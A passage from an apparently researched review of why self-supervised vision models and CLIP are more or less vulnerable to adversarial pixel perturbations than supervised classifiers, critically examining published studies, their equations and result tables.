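The absence of labels alone cannot explain the ImageNet results, because SimCLR lost more of its accuracy than the supervised model under per-image attacks, while BYOL and MoCoV3 lost less. Researchers have therefore looked for causes in the details of each method: which images training pushes apart, which extra layers and image alterations it uses, how the added classifier reacts to changed features, and which visual patterns the model learns to rely on.

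### What the contrastive loss does to the features

Take one altered copy of a photograph and let z be its feature vector. Let z⁺ be the vector of another altered copy of the same photograph, and let z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on be the vectors of M other images, called negatives. All vectors have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, usually one with many dimensions. The dot product z·z⁺ measures how similar two vectors are, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The contrastive loss is the average, over many photographs, of

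−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(z·zᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

The loss falls when z and z⁺ move closer together and when the negatives move away. The temperature τ is a positive constant that determines how much the most similar negatives dominate the sum. At τ = 0.5, a negative with a similarity of 0.8 counts about five times as much as one with a similarity of 0, so training pushes it away about five times as hard. Very similar negatives often belong to the same class as the photograph, in which case researchers call them false negatives.

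What this loss does with a very large number of negatives was worked out by Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They subtract log M, which does not depend on the encoder, and prove that the rest approaches

−(1/τ) · E[ z·z⁺ ] + E[ log E⁻[ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ] ]

Here E averages over photographs and E⁻ over negatives. The first term is smallest when both copies of every photograph have the same vector (alignment). The second is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly (uniformity). No encoder can fully achieve both with a finite set of photographs, because perfect alignment puts all copies of a photograph at a single point and leaves gaps between the points, so training results in a compromise. When Wang and Isola trained small networks to map CIFAR-10 images onto a circle, the contrastive network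 spread them more evenly than a supervised one did.

Wang and Isola considered uniformity an advantage because it preserves information about the images. Encoders that scored well on alignment and uniformity also did well on later tasks. Gupta and colleagues argue that uniformity also makes a model easier to fool.

### From false negatives to thin margins

One argument is that false negatives cause training to spread out individual images, whereas supervised training spreads out whole classes. Spreading out individual images leaves the classes poorly separated, so more images lie close to a boundary between classes, where a small perturbation can push them across.

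For example, a model might represent images from ten classes as points on a circle. If supervised training gathers each class at a single point, with the points 36 degrees apart, every image is 18 degrees from the nearest class boundary. If the images are instead spread evenly around the circle, each class can still occupy its own 36-degree arc, so a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. But the average distance to a boundary is now only 9 degrees, and images at the ends of an arc have almost no margin. Clean accuracy can be the same in both cases, even though an attacker has to move the average image only half as far in the second.

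The first step has the most theoretical support, which comes from a theorem by Wang and Isola. Gupta and colleagues misprint its formula, taking the logarithm before averaging over negatives, which reduces the second term to an average dot product. Any arrangement whose vectors average to zero minimises that quantity, even two tight clusters at opposite poles, so the misprinted formula would not imply uniformity. The original theorem does imply it, but for the vectors that enter the loss. SimCLR computes these with a small extra network called a projection head, which users normally discard after training. The added classifier reads an earlier layer, where the theorem doesn't require the features to be uniform.

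The second step is a rough geometric estimate. Gupta and colleagues divide the sphere's surface among C classes or N images and treat the resulting areas as distances. Dividing the area per class by the area per image gives N/C, which would be 5,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. But in the 128 dimensions that SimCLR commonly uses for its loss, distance grows roughly with the 127th root of area, so the ratio of distances is only about 1.07. The published derivation therefore doesn't prove their conclusion, but the corrected ratio supports it, because a ratio near 1 means that images of the same class lie almost as far apart as images of different classes.

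Gupta and colleagues also measured the separation directly on CIFAR-10. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class in the supervised contrastive network, and 1.19 times in SimCLR. This is better evidence for the second step than the geometry, but it compares only two training methods.

They support the third step with intuition and the observation that deep classifiers are typically smooth. A margin in feature space does not translate directly into a margin in pixels. Roughly,

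smallest successful perturbation ≈ distance to the boundary in feature space / how fast the features move when the pixels change

A network with half the margin of another would still be harder to fool if, as the input changed, its features moved only a third as fast. Contrastive training could well affect this speed too, which the distance ratios don't measure, since it teaches the encoder to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured copies of an image.

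The published ImageNet models that Gupta and colleagues tested fit their account fairly well. The methods that spread images out (SimCLR, SwAV and MoCoV3) did worse than BYOL or DINO on the same architecture. But these models also differ in many other ways, so changing the negatives within one method is a stronger test.

### Removing suspected false negatives

Gupta and colleagues did this by modifying SimCLR so that it stops pushing away images that probably belong to the same class. Without labels, the method estimates which images those are from the similarity of their features. If an image's similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold, it no longer counts as a negative. The features are unreliable early in training, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and gradually falls to 0.7. The table compares this method with a fixed threshold and with two earlier techniques, FNC and IFND. FNC removes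 the most similar negatives by a fixed rule, and IFND groups images into clusters that serve as provisional labels.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
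| SimCLR, fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1% | 21.3% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| SimCLR, threshold falling from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 8.7% |

The paper's headline result is that the method closes up to 68% of the gap between SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning. That figure compares relative drops under FGSM, a weak attack, at the large budget of 16/255. For AutoAttack at 1/255, the paper reports 58%. In plain accuracy, the method recovered 5.6 of the 10.6 points that separated the two networks, or 53%.

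The remaining gap looks larger against supervised contrastive learning than it would against ordinary supervised training. In the same study, the cross-entropy network kept 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, slightly less than the modified SimCLR's 19.3%. On CIFAR-10, then, changing how SimCLR chooses negatives was enough to remove its disadvantage against an ordinary supervised model. This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the architecture and the general method stayed the same.

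It doesn't show that false negatives account for everything. FNC and IFND raised clean accuracy by more than the new method did, but they raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. Either they removed the wrong images or removal helps only when done in a particular way. The paper is also inconsistent about how its own method treats suspected false negatives. Its explanation of the formula adds them to the positives, which training pulls closer, but a later passage says that using them as positives harms robustness. If the method did pull them closer, the gain would combine the effect of doing so with the effect of no longer treating them as negatives. A cleaner test would use the true labels to drop every same-class negative and change nothing else.

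If false negatives explain the advantage of labels over SimCLR, that advantage should shrink as the number of classes grows. With classes of equal size, about one negative in ten is false on CIFAR-10, one in a hundred on CIFAR-100 and one in a thousand on ImageNet. The advantage did shrink from about 11 points on CIFAR-10 to 3 on CIFAR-100, but SimCLR also did much worse than the supervised model on ImageNet, where false negatives are rare. The loss gives extra weight to similar negatives, which might partly offset that rarity. It seems at least as likely that another effect of labels matters more on ImageNet. Supervised training pulls images of the same class together, whereas removing false negatives only stops the loss from pushing them apart.

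Çağatan and colleagues looked for the same link between class separation and vulnerability in their eight ImageNet encoders. They measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 images, both with linear probes and after fine-tuning, and report no meaningful correlation with the accuracy lost under attack. With only eight models, which differ in many respects, they could easily have missed a modest effect. MoCoV3 is harder to reconcile with the false-negative account, because it too treats other photographs of the same class as negatives, yet it was the most robust of the eight ResNets. False negatives may explain why SimCLR is less robust than it could be, but they do not make every contrastive model less robust than a supervised one.

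### The classifier on top

Because an attack also passes through the added classifier, Çağatan and colleagues tried to separate the classifier's contribution from the encoder's by comparing how much an attack changes the features with how much it changes the output scores. If z and s are the features and scores for an ordinary image, and z′ and s′ those for its adversarial version, they define

direction ratio D = mean(1 − cos(s, s′)) / mean(1 − cos(z, z′))

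magnitude ratio M = mean‖s − s′‖ / mean‖z − z′‖

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so D compares how much the scores and the features change direction. M compares the lengths of the two changes. High values suggest that the final layer amplifies what it receives. This is the interpretation in the paper's text, but a table caption labels high values as a sign that the encoder dominates.

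The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts each model's relative drop from both ratios. For linear probes on ImageNet, under FGSM at 0.25/255, the predicted drop in percent is 2.90 + 33.23D + 1.45M. The last column below shows the drops this equation predicts from the published ratios.

| ResNet-50 with linear classifier | D | M | Measured drop | Drop from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
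| Supervised | 1.4 | 3.0 | 49% | 54% |
| SimCLR | 1.0 | 7.7 | 65% | 47% |
| MoCoV3 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 43% | 42% |
| BYOL | 0.9 | 12.5 | 47% | 51% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.9 | 9.4 | 40% | 46% |
| VICReg | 0.9 | 9.3 | 40% | 46% |
| DINO | 1.2 | 14.1 | 67% | 63% |
| SwAV | 1.2 | 17.4 | 67% | 68% |

R², the share of the variation between models that an equation accounts for, was 0.56 on ImageNet, 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100. In the main paper, Çağatan and colleagues attribute these fits to the direction ratio, but their supplement shows that each equation uses both ratios. With only eight models, two random predictors would produce an average R² of about 0.29, so the ImageNet fit is weak evidence. The ImageNet equation is also least accurate for SimCLR, the model whose poor result most needs explaining, and underestimates its drop by 18 points.

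Every self-supervised model had a much higher magnitude ratio (M) than the supervised one on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on features of a fixed length. But M also depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Doubling all the scores doubles M without changing any prediction. MoCoV3 had an M of 10.9 but lost less accuracy than the supervised model, whose M was 3.0, so a high M doesn't by itself make a model fragile.

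After fine-tuning, R² fell to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CIFAR-100, and a higher direction ratio was now associated with a smaller drop. SwAV lost 17% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, the least of the eight, although its D was still 1.7. With all five sets of results combined, R² was 0.24. Çağatan and colleagues infer that a fine-tuned classifier learns to keep its predictions stable even when the features change direction. But fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier caused the improvement.

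The ratios also come from the attack whose success they are meant to explain. A successful attack necessarily changes the scores, so we should expect some association between the ratios and the drop whatever the cause. The models also kept almost the same ranking when the researchers replaced the ImageNet classifier with new probes for other datasets, so much of the difference between linearly probed models probably lies in the encoder. Çağatan and colleagues add that stronger attacks might exploit the encoder differently from FGSM.

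### Training design and the three versions of MoCo

The three versions of MoCo use the same kind of contrastive loss, but they differ in training design and differ greatly in robustness. The first version compares each image with a stored queue of negatives, whose features come from a momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the main encoder. The second adds stronger image alterations and a projection head with several layers. The third removes the queue, uses larger batches and adds a prediction head, a small network that predicts one copy's features from the other's. The drops below are averages from the supplement by Çağatan and colleagues.

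| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks | Drop, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, version 1 | 60.6% | 66% | 77% | 71% |
| MoCo, version 2 | 67.7% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
| MoCo, version 3, after 100 epochs | 68.9% | 56% | 40% | 48% |
| MoCo, version 3, after 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% |

The second and third versions improved mainly against different kinds of attack, which the overall averages don't show. Between the first and second versions, the drop under universal attacks almost halved, while the drop under per-image attacks hardly changed. Between the second and the fully trained third version, most of the gain was against per-image attacks. Longer training and higher clean accuracy explain little of that later gain, because after only 100 epochs the third version had about the same clean accuracy as the second, and its drop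 under per-image attacks was already eight points smaller.

Çağatan and colleagues credit the first improvement mainly to the projection head and the second to the prediction head and larger batches. This is plausible, since a projection head separates the contrastive loss from the features the classifier uses, which might keep the loss from spreading those features out. But they didn't add the components one at a time. They used checkpoints, the trained weights published by the developers, and acknowledge that they had no perfectly controlled baselines. The image alterations changed between versions along with the extra layers, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

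Their suggestion that momentum encoders contribute to robustness is less convincing. They point out that BYOL and MoCoV3 both have one and did well. But the first version of MoCo also had one and was the most fragile contrastive ResNet in the study. DINO has one too, and its ResNet version did worse than the supervised model under per-image attacks. Barlow Twins and VICReg have neither a momentum encoder nor a prediction head, and they lost 54% under those attacks, the same as MoCoV3.

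BYOL offers a somewhat better test of image alterations. Çağatan and colleagues compared a version trained with only cropping and colour changes to one trained with the full set of alterations in batches of 128 images. Their clean accuracies were almost equal (69.2% and 69.7%), so clean accuracy cannot explain a difference. The version with fewer alterations had the larger drop under both per-image attacks (60% against 57%) and universal ones (48% against 41%). Batch size had little effect, as the average drops under all attacks were 49% with batches of 128 images and 50% with batches of 512, close to the 48% of standard BYOL. Varied alterations thus seem to help a little, mostly against universal perturbations.

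### Which features a model learns

Another line of research concerns which patterns in the images the features respond to, rather than how the features are arranged. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that help predict the label, but that people cannot interpret these patterns and tiny changes can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

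For a task with two classes, y = −1 and y = 1, let g(x) be a number computed from image x. In the definitions of Ilyas's group, g is a useful feature if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. It might be a faint texture, common in pictures of cats, that an attacker can add to a picture of a dog.

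To test the theory, the researchers built artificial training sets. For each original image, they adjusted another image until a trained network's internal features for the two matched. An ordinary network produces images that look like noise to people but contain the patterns the network uses, while an adversarially trained network produces images that keep recognisable shapes and colours. New classifiers trained on the noise-like images did well on normal photographs, which supported the claim that the patterns are predictive. Classifiers given ordinary training on the recognisable images appeared to resist attack.

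All of this work used supervised models, which learn to use anything that predicts a label. Models trained without labels have a different task, so they might learn different patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this by training four kinds of model on such artificial images: a supervised ResNet-50, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They added linear probes to the label-free models and compared each model's accuracy on normal test images with that of the same kind of model trained on normal photographs.

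On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the supervised model trained on non-robust features reached 65% of its normal accuracy, the diffusion model 14% and SimCLR 7%. (The paper's summary column gives 13% as the lowest of the four, so one of the published figures must be wrong, but the label-free models did far worse either way.) With robust features, those figures rose to 88%, 86% and 78%. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 43% of its normal accuracy with non-robust features and 79% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that adversarial examples made for one kind of model rarely fool the others.

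The experiment doesn't show that label-free models are harder to fool because they ignore these shortcuts, since the non-robust features came from supervised networks. SimCLR failed to learn from those features but could still have shortcuts of its own, and the success of white-box attacks on it suggests that it does. Noise-like images may also be unusually hard for label-free methods to learn from, because cropping and recolouring could destroy faint patterns and there is little structure from which to fill in a missing patch. A model might fail to learn such patterns from artificial images and still respond to them in photographs.

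Li and colleagues also tested whether training on the supposedly robust images produces robust models. Label-free encoders trained on them had little or no robustness to AutoAttack, and even the supervised classifier had only limited robustness. The patterns available in the training data therefore can't be the only cause of vulnerability. The poor transfer between kinds of model is also a reason to distrust comparisons that compute all their attacks on a supervised model.

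### Fine detail and masked autoencoders

Researchers have proposed a more specific explanation for masked autoencoders, based on how much a model depends on fine detail. An image can be split into low frequencies, which describe gradual changes such as the broad shape of an object against the sky, and high frequencies, which describe edges, fine texture and noise. Natural images have relatively little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation of one or two steps per colour value is large compared with the detail normally present at those frequencies. A model that depends on fine detail should therefore be easier to fool with small changes.

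*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) attributes MAE's weakness to its strong dependence on medium and high frequencies. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, MAE's accuracy was 11.9% lower than the supervised baseline's under PGD attack and 4.5% lower under AutoAttack. The smaller gap under AutoAttack suggests that part of the PGD gap comes from the choice of attack. BEiT and PeCo, which also learn by filling in hidden patches, resisted attacks much better than MAE. They predict entries from a learned catalogue of patch types, while MAE predicts raw pixels, so the prediction target may matter more than the masking.

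Learning to produce fine detail may not by itself make a model depend on it. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) fine-tuned models that had learned to sharpen blurred images, enlarge small ones, remove noise or restore missing frequencies. These models were generally more robust than MAE and SimMIM, which learn by predicting hidden pixels, even though sharpening and enlarging also require a network to produce fine detail. The tests included FGSM and PGD as well as common corruptions and drawings of objects.

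The two findings fit together if the important factor is the encoder's input during training. A network that restores blurred images receives inputs without fine detail and has to infer it from broad shapes. MAE receives fewer patches, but they are sharp, so it can use their texture to fill in the missing patches nearby. One way to test this would be to train MAE on slightly blurred patches while keeping the original pixels as the target.

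## Is CLIP easier to fool with small pixel changes than a supervised classifier?

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million web images and their accompanying text. The model can classify images zero-shot by comparing them with written class descriptions. In January 2021, a week after its release, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* showed that it is easy to attack.

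Fort tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, describing each class with a single word, such as "airplane" or "frog". CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly, slightly fewer than a small supervised network would. For each attack, he chose a wrong class and changed the pixels in small steps to raise that class's probability. After fewer than 100 steps, CLIP typically gave the wrong class a probability above 90%, although the picture still looked much the same. Fort did not limit how much the pixels could change overall, and he did not attack a supervised network. His experiment therefore shows that CLIP has adversarial examples, but not whether they are easier to find than a supervised classifier's.

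### How an attack on CLIP works

Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the description of class k. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the score of class k as

s_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. The class descriptions do not depend on the image, so their text vectors stay constant throughout the attack, even when a class has many descriptions. For ImageNet, CLIP usually averages the vectors of 80 descriptions per class, such as "a photo of a large dog" and "a photo of a little dog".

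To change the prediction from the correct class y to a wrong class j, the attacker has to raise s_j − s_y. Let z be the image's feature vector φ(x), and u the same vector scaled to length 1. Scale the two text vectors to length 1 as well, and let w be the vector for j minus the vector for y. Then

∇ₓ(s_j − s_y) = J(x)ᵀ · [ w − (u·w)u ] / ‖z‖

where J(x) again describes how each feature responds to each input value. In feature space, w points from the correct description towards the wrong one. The subtraction removes the part of w that would only lengthen or shorten the image's vector, since length has no effect on a cosine. Multiplying by J(x)ᵀ then translates the remaining direction into pixel changes. FGSM and PGD need only gradients of this kind, so they work on zero-shot CLIP just as they do on an ordinary classifier.

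How far the scores can move depends on the image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for two encoders that process the same image. The same reasoning applies to one encoder and two images, and for every description t it gives

| cos(φ(x+δ), ψ(t)) − cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

If the correct description scores 0.04 higher than the runner-up, for example, the attacker has to move the image's features by at least 1% of their length. A poor description can reduce that gap, but the attack still works only if small pixel changes can move the encoder's features far enough to close it.

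Fort also tested the same attacked images with different class descriptions. He had altered one picture of an airplane until CLIP classified it as "frog", and with a second list of class names CLIP classified it as "toad". Another airplane, altered towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Errors carried over much less to such indirect descriptions than to synonyms. Fort took the results as a sign that the altered image resembles the whole concept to CLIP, and that the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of one label. A simpler explanation for the synonyms is that the text encoder gives "frog" and "toad" nearly the same vector, so every image, attacked or not, gets nearly the same score for both.

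Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* that attacks carry over less well to detailed descriptions. They used PGD to make images from six animal classes less similar to a simple description, such as "a photo of a platypus", then checked whether the images also became less similar to other descriptions of the correct class. Similarity to the original description fell for every image. Similarity to descriptions written by a language model, such as one comparing the platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, fell for 64.8% of images. It fell for only 28.6% when they used a method that also cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with the descriptions.

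These figures do not contradict Fort's. The patches change the encoder's input, so wording alone can't explain the lowest figure. Similarity to the correct class can also fall without changing the prediction, or rise while similarity to a wrong class rises further. Fort pulled each image towards a particular wrong class, whereas this attack only pushed it away from one phrase. An image can move away from a phrase in many directions, most of which need not lead away from every other description of the same animal.

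### Unfamiliar pictures are not attacks

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests on natural distribution shifts, which are sets of unaltered images that differ from those in ImageNet. They include sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and photographs of objects in unusual positions. On seven such datasets, CLIP's developers found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

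The CLIP paper cautions that this doesn't show that supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap, because CLIP also had a larger and more varied training set and learned from language. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted datasets. Both versions used the same encoder, so part of zero-shot CLIP's advantage must come from how it classifies the features.

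Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, repeated the test with four pairs of models, each a CLIP model and a supervised ImageNet model of the same nominal architecture. CLIP's ResNet-50 averaged 47.5% over the seven datasets and the supervised ResNet-50 averaged 38.1%, although CLIP's was 16 points worse on ImageNet. The makers of one of the seven datasets chose its photographs because a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified them. Without that dataset, CLIP's lead shrinks to about seven points. For the ViT-B/32 pair, CLIP's average lead was only 1.5 points and came entirely from sketches and artistic renditions. The supervised model did better on the other five datasets.

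Wang and colleagues suspect that some of CLIP's success comes from training images that resemble the test images. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, fell when they removed test images similar to those in a public photo collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. But the removed images may also have been the easiest, so accuracy might have fallen anyway. CLIP also did worse than its supervised counterpart on ImageNetV2 in all four pairs, so this overlap can't explain why it does better on sketches.

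Success on natural shifts indicates little about resistance to attacks. A model that recognises most sketches can still be fooled, because an attacker needs only one permitted change that moves an image across a class boundary. Even a very varied collection of ordinary pictures is unlikely to include an image changed in that way.

### Four pairs of models under ten attacks

In their direct comparison, Wang and colleagues attacked these four pairs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on the CIFAR-10 test set. Each attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit) and succeeded if the model chose any wrong class. The white-box attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD) and MIM (which adds momentum to BIM). Four transfer attacks used a supervised ResNet-152 as the substitute model. Two black-box attacks, NES and SPSA, estimated the gradient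 from the model's output scores on randomly altered copies of an image.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet, with the four transfer attacks averaged. The last column gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation DeepFool found.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Transfer | NES | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 52.0% | 57.9% | 0.51/255 |
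| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 30.5% | 0.05/255 |
| Supervised ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 48.7% | 57.5% | 0.56/255 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 55.4% | 36.2% | 0.08/255 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 76.6% | 72.0% | 1.25/255 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 61.6% | 41.0% | 0.20/255 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 16.1% | 0.7% | 79.4% | 75.5% | 1.02/255 |
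| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 0.23/255 |

At 8/255, BIM reduced every model's accuracy to nearly zero, so the perturbation size needed to fool each model is more informative than its white-box accuracy. The supervised models took perturbations four to ten times as large to fool as CLIP did.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the medians appear to count images that a model misclassified from the start as needing a perturbation of zero. The median would then be the perturbation budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. The transfer results fit this reading, because with one borderline exception, the median is above 8/255 wherever accuracy at 8/255 is above 50%, and below it otherwise. CLIP's ResNet-50 starts at 60% accuracy and reaches 50% after losing about one in six of its correct answers, while the supervised ResNet-50 starts at 76% and has to lose about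 one in three. If the number of fooled images grew in proportion to the budget, correcting for this would reduce the ratio to roughly between three and five. The correction is crude, but it suggests that the difference in clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues write that CLIP is also more vulnerable than standard models to transfer and black-box attacks. On ImageNet, the relative drops support this for black-box attacks only. (They are approximate, because the clean accuracies come from the full validation set.)

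| Architecture | Transfer, supervised | Transfer, CLIP | NES, supervised | NES, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32% | 12% | 24% | 49% |
| ResNet-101 | 36% | 11% | 25% | 42% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 36% |

Under transfer attacks, CLIP's ViTs had lower accuracy than the supervised ViTs only because they started lower. CLIP's ResNets lost about a third as much accuracy as the supervised ResNets, probably in large part because the substitute model used to create the attacks was also a supervised ResNet. Under NES, which needs no substitute, every CLIP model lost a much larger share of its accuracy. SPSA gave nearly the same results. Both attacks ran for only 12 steps at this budget, so these results measure vulnerability to a brief search. A longer search would probably have lowered the accuracy of all eight models further.

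Wang and colleagues found that CLIP's effective robustness was comparable with that of the supervised models on average, but the results differed between ResNets and ViTs. Over all ten attacks on ImageNet, CLIP's relative drop was slightly smaller than the supervised model's in the ResNet pairs (54% against 56%, and 52% against 58%) and larger in the ViT pairs (47% against 38%, and 48% against 42%). Effective robustness also depends on a curve for supervised models, which is used to predict CLIP's expected accuracy, and the study attacked only four supervised models. Their clean accuracies are all above 76%, while those of the matching CLIP models are between 60% and 67%, so the accuracy expected of CLIP is an extrapolation.

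The ResNet results were different on CIFAR-10, where CLIP was harder to fool. The supervised encoders had linear probes, while CLIP again classified zero-shot. The NES attack left CLIP's ResNet-50 with 17.7% accuracy and the supervised one with 1.1%. For ResNet-101, the figures were 33.9% and 3.0%. Fooling CLIP also took perturbations about twice as large in both pairs, although all of them were tiny (0.1/255 or less) and the published values have only one significant digit.

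The ViT-B/32 pair agreed with the ImageNet results. Under the NES attack, CLIP had 61.1% accuracy and the supervised model had 87.3%. The median smallest perturbation that fooled the model was 0.5/255 for CLIP and 2.7/255 for the supervised model. Both models had at least 88% accuracy under the mildest transfer attack, so their clean accuracy must have been high, and a difference in clean accuracy can't explain the fivefold gap in perturbation size. The supervised ViT-B/16 result on CIFAR-10 is unusable because the study lists 91.1% accuracy under BIM and 0% under DeepFool for the same network.

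The ResNet result may have reversed because the supervised networks had an advantage on ImageNet, the dataset they trained on, and lost it on CIFAR-10. But the supervised ViT-B/32 also trained on ImageNet, and it kept its lead on CIFAR-10. The study gives fairly consistent evidence that CLIP's ViTs are easier to fool than supervised ones, but which ResNets are easier to fool depends on the dataset.

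### An attack that made CLIP look robust

In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that CLIP resisted the FGSM attack better than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained vision transformer. They wanted to use CLIP to judge whether heavily altered images still show the original object, so they ran what they call a quick experiment to test its resistance to attack. The attack was meant to change the prediction from the correct class to a chosen wrong class, the target. The table shows the probabilities each model assigned to these two classes.

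| Steps | CLIP, correct class | CLIP, target | XCiT, correct class | XCiT, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1% | 74% | 7% |
| 20 | 51% | 10% | 41% | 20% |
| 40 | 40% | 14% | 26% | 31% |
| 60 | 22% | 21% | 14% | 48% |
| 80 | 18% | 33% | 13% | 52% |

XCiT assigned the target class a higher probability than the correct class by step 40, while CLIP did so only by step 80. However, the paper doesn't report the step size, the limit on pixel changes or the number of images, and the number of steps alone doesn't show how much an image changed. Adversarial training is meant to protect a model against changes up to a fixed size, and this attack may have gone far beyond that. The target also started with a much higher probability in XCiT than in CLIP, so the attack had to raise it more in CLIP. FGSM usually takes a single step, so this must have been a repeated version, which the paper doesn't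 describe.

Schlarmann and colleagues fixed the budget and used a much stronger attack, the first two parts of AutoAttack for 100 steps each, against zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% at both 2/255 and 4/255. On 13 other datasets, its accuracy also fell to 0.0% at both budgets, except for 0.1% on a set of sketches at 2/255. Versions of this encoder adversarially fine-tuned with two methods, TeCoA and FARE, kept between 17% and 44% accuracy on ImageNet under the same attack at 4/255. The quick experiment used a smaller undefended CLIP, ViT-B/32, but it is also very unlikely to match an adversarially trained network when both face a strong attack with the same budget.

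The CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues also show how a weak attack can mislead. At 8/255, FGSM left the largest CLIP ResNet in the study with 62.8% accuracy and the supervised ResNet-50 with 34.6%, so CLIP would have seemed much harder to fool if FGSM had been the only attack. BIM, with the same limit on pixel changes, reduced both to 0%. The median smallest perturbation that fooled that CLIP model was about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM's single step of 8/255 is roughly a hundred times larger, which is too large for the gradient to be reliable.

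Schlarmann's group found that even an iterative attack can fail because it stops too early. When they tried to make a chat model built on CLIP's encoder produce an exact sentence, attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often than attacks with 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also considered CLIP resilient to black-box attacks and suggested hiding its gradients from attackers. Wang's transfer results partly support the claim of resilience, since CLIP's ViTs lost only 3% to 6% of their accuracy to perturbations made for a ResNet-152. But the CLIP models lost 35% to 49% to NES, which doesn't need access to the gradients. Hiding the gradients therefore gives little protection if attackers can submit images and read the output scores.

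CLIP's collapse at 2/255 shows that it is not robust, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not attack an undefended supervised classifier for comparison, and one might have collapsed too. Gupta and colleagues found that PGD at 1/255 reduced a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.7%.

### What else differs between the models

The direct comparison pairs each CLIP model with a supervised model of the same name, but several other differences could contribute to the gap:

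- **The classifier on top.** A supervised network learns its final layer from labelled photographs, while zero-shot CLIP takes it from text. Wang and colleagues tested whether better wording helps by searching automatically for words to put before each class name, which produced phrases such as "lovely picture show the". On ImageNet, this changed accuracy under attack by less than four percentage points in every pair. They did not attack a linear probe trained on CLIP's features, which would have made the two kinds of classifier more alike.

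- **Architecture.** CLIP's ResNet-50 is not the standard ResNet-50. Its developers changed the first layers, the way the network reduces the size of its internal images, and the final pooling step, any of which might affect robustness. The ViTs differ less, so the ViT pairs are the fairer comparison.

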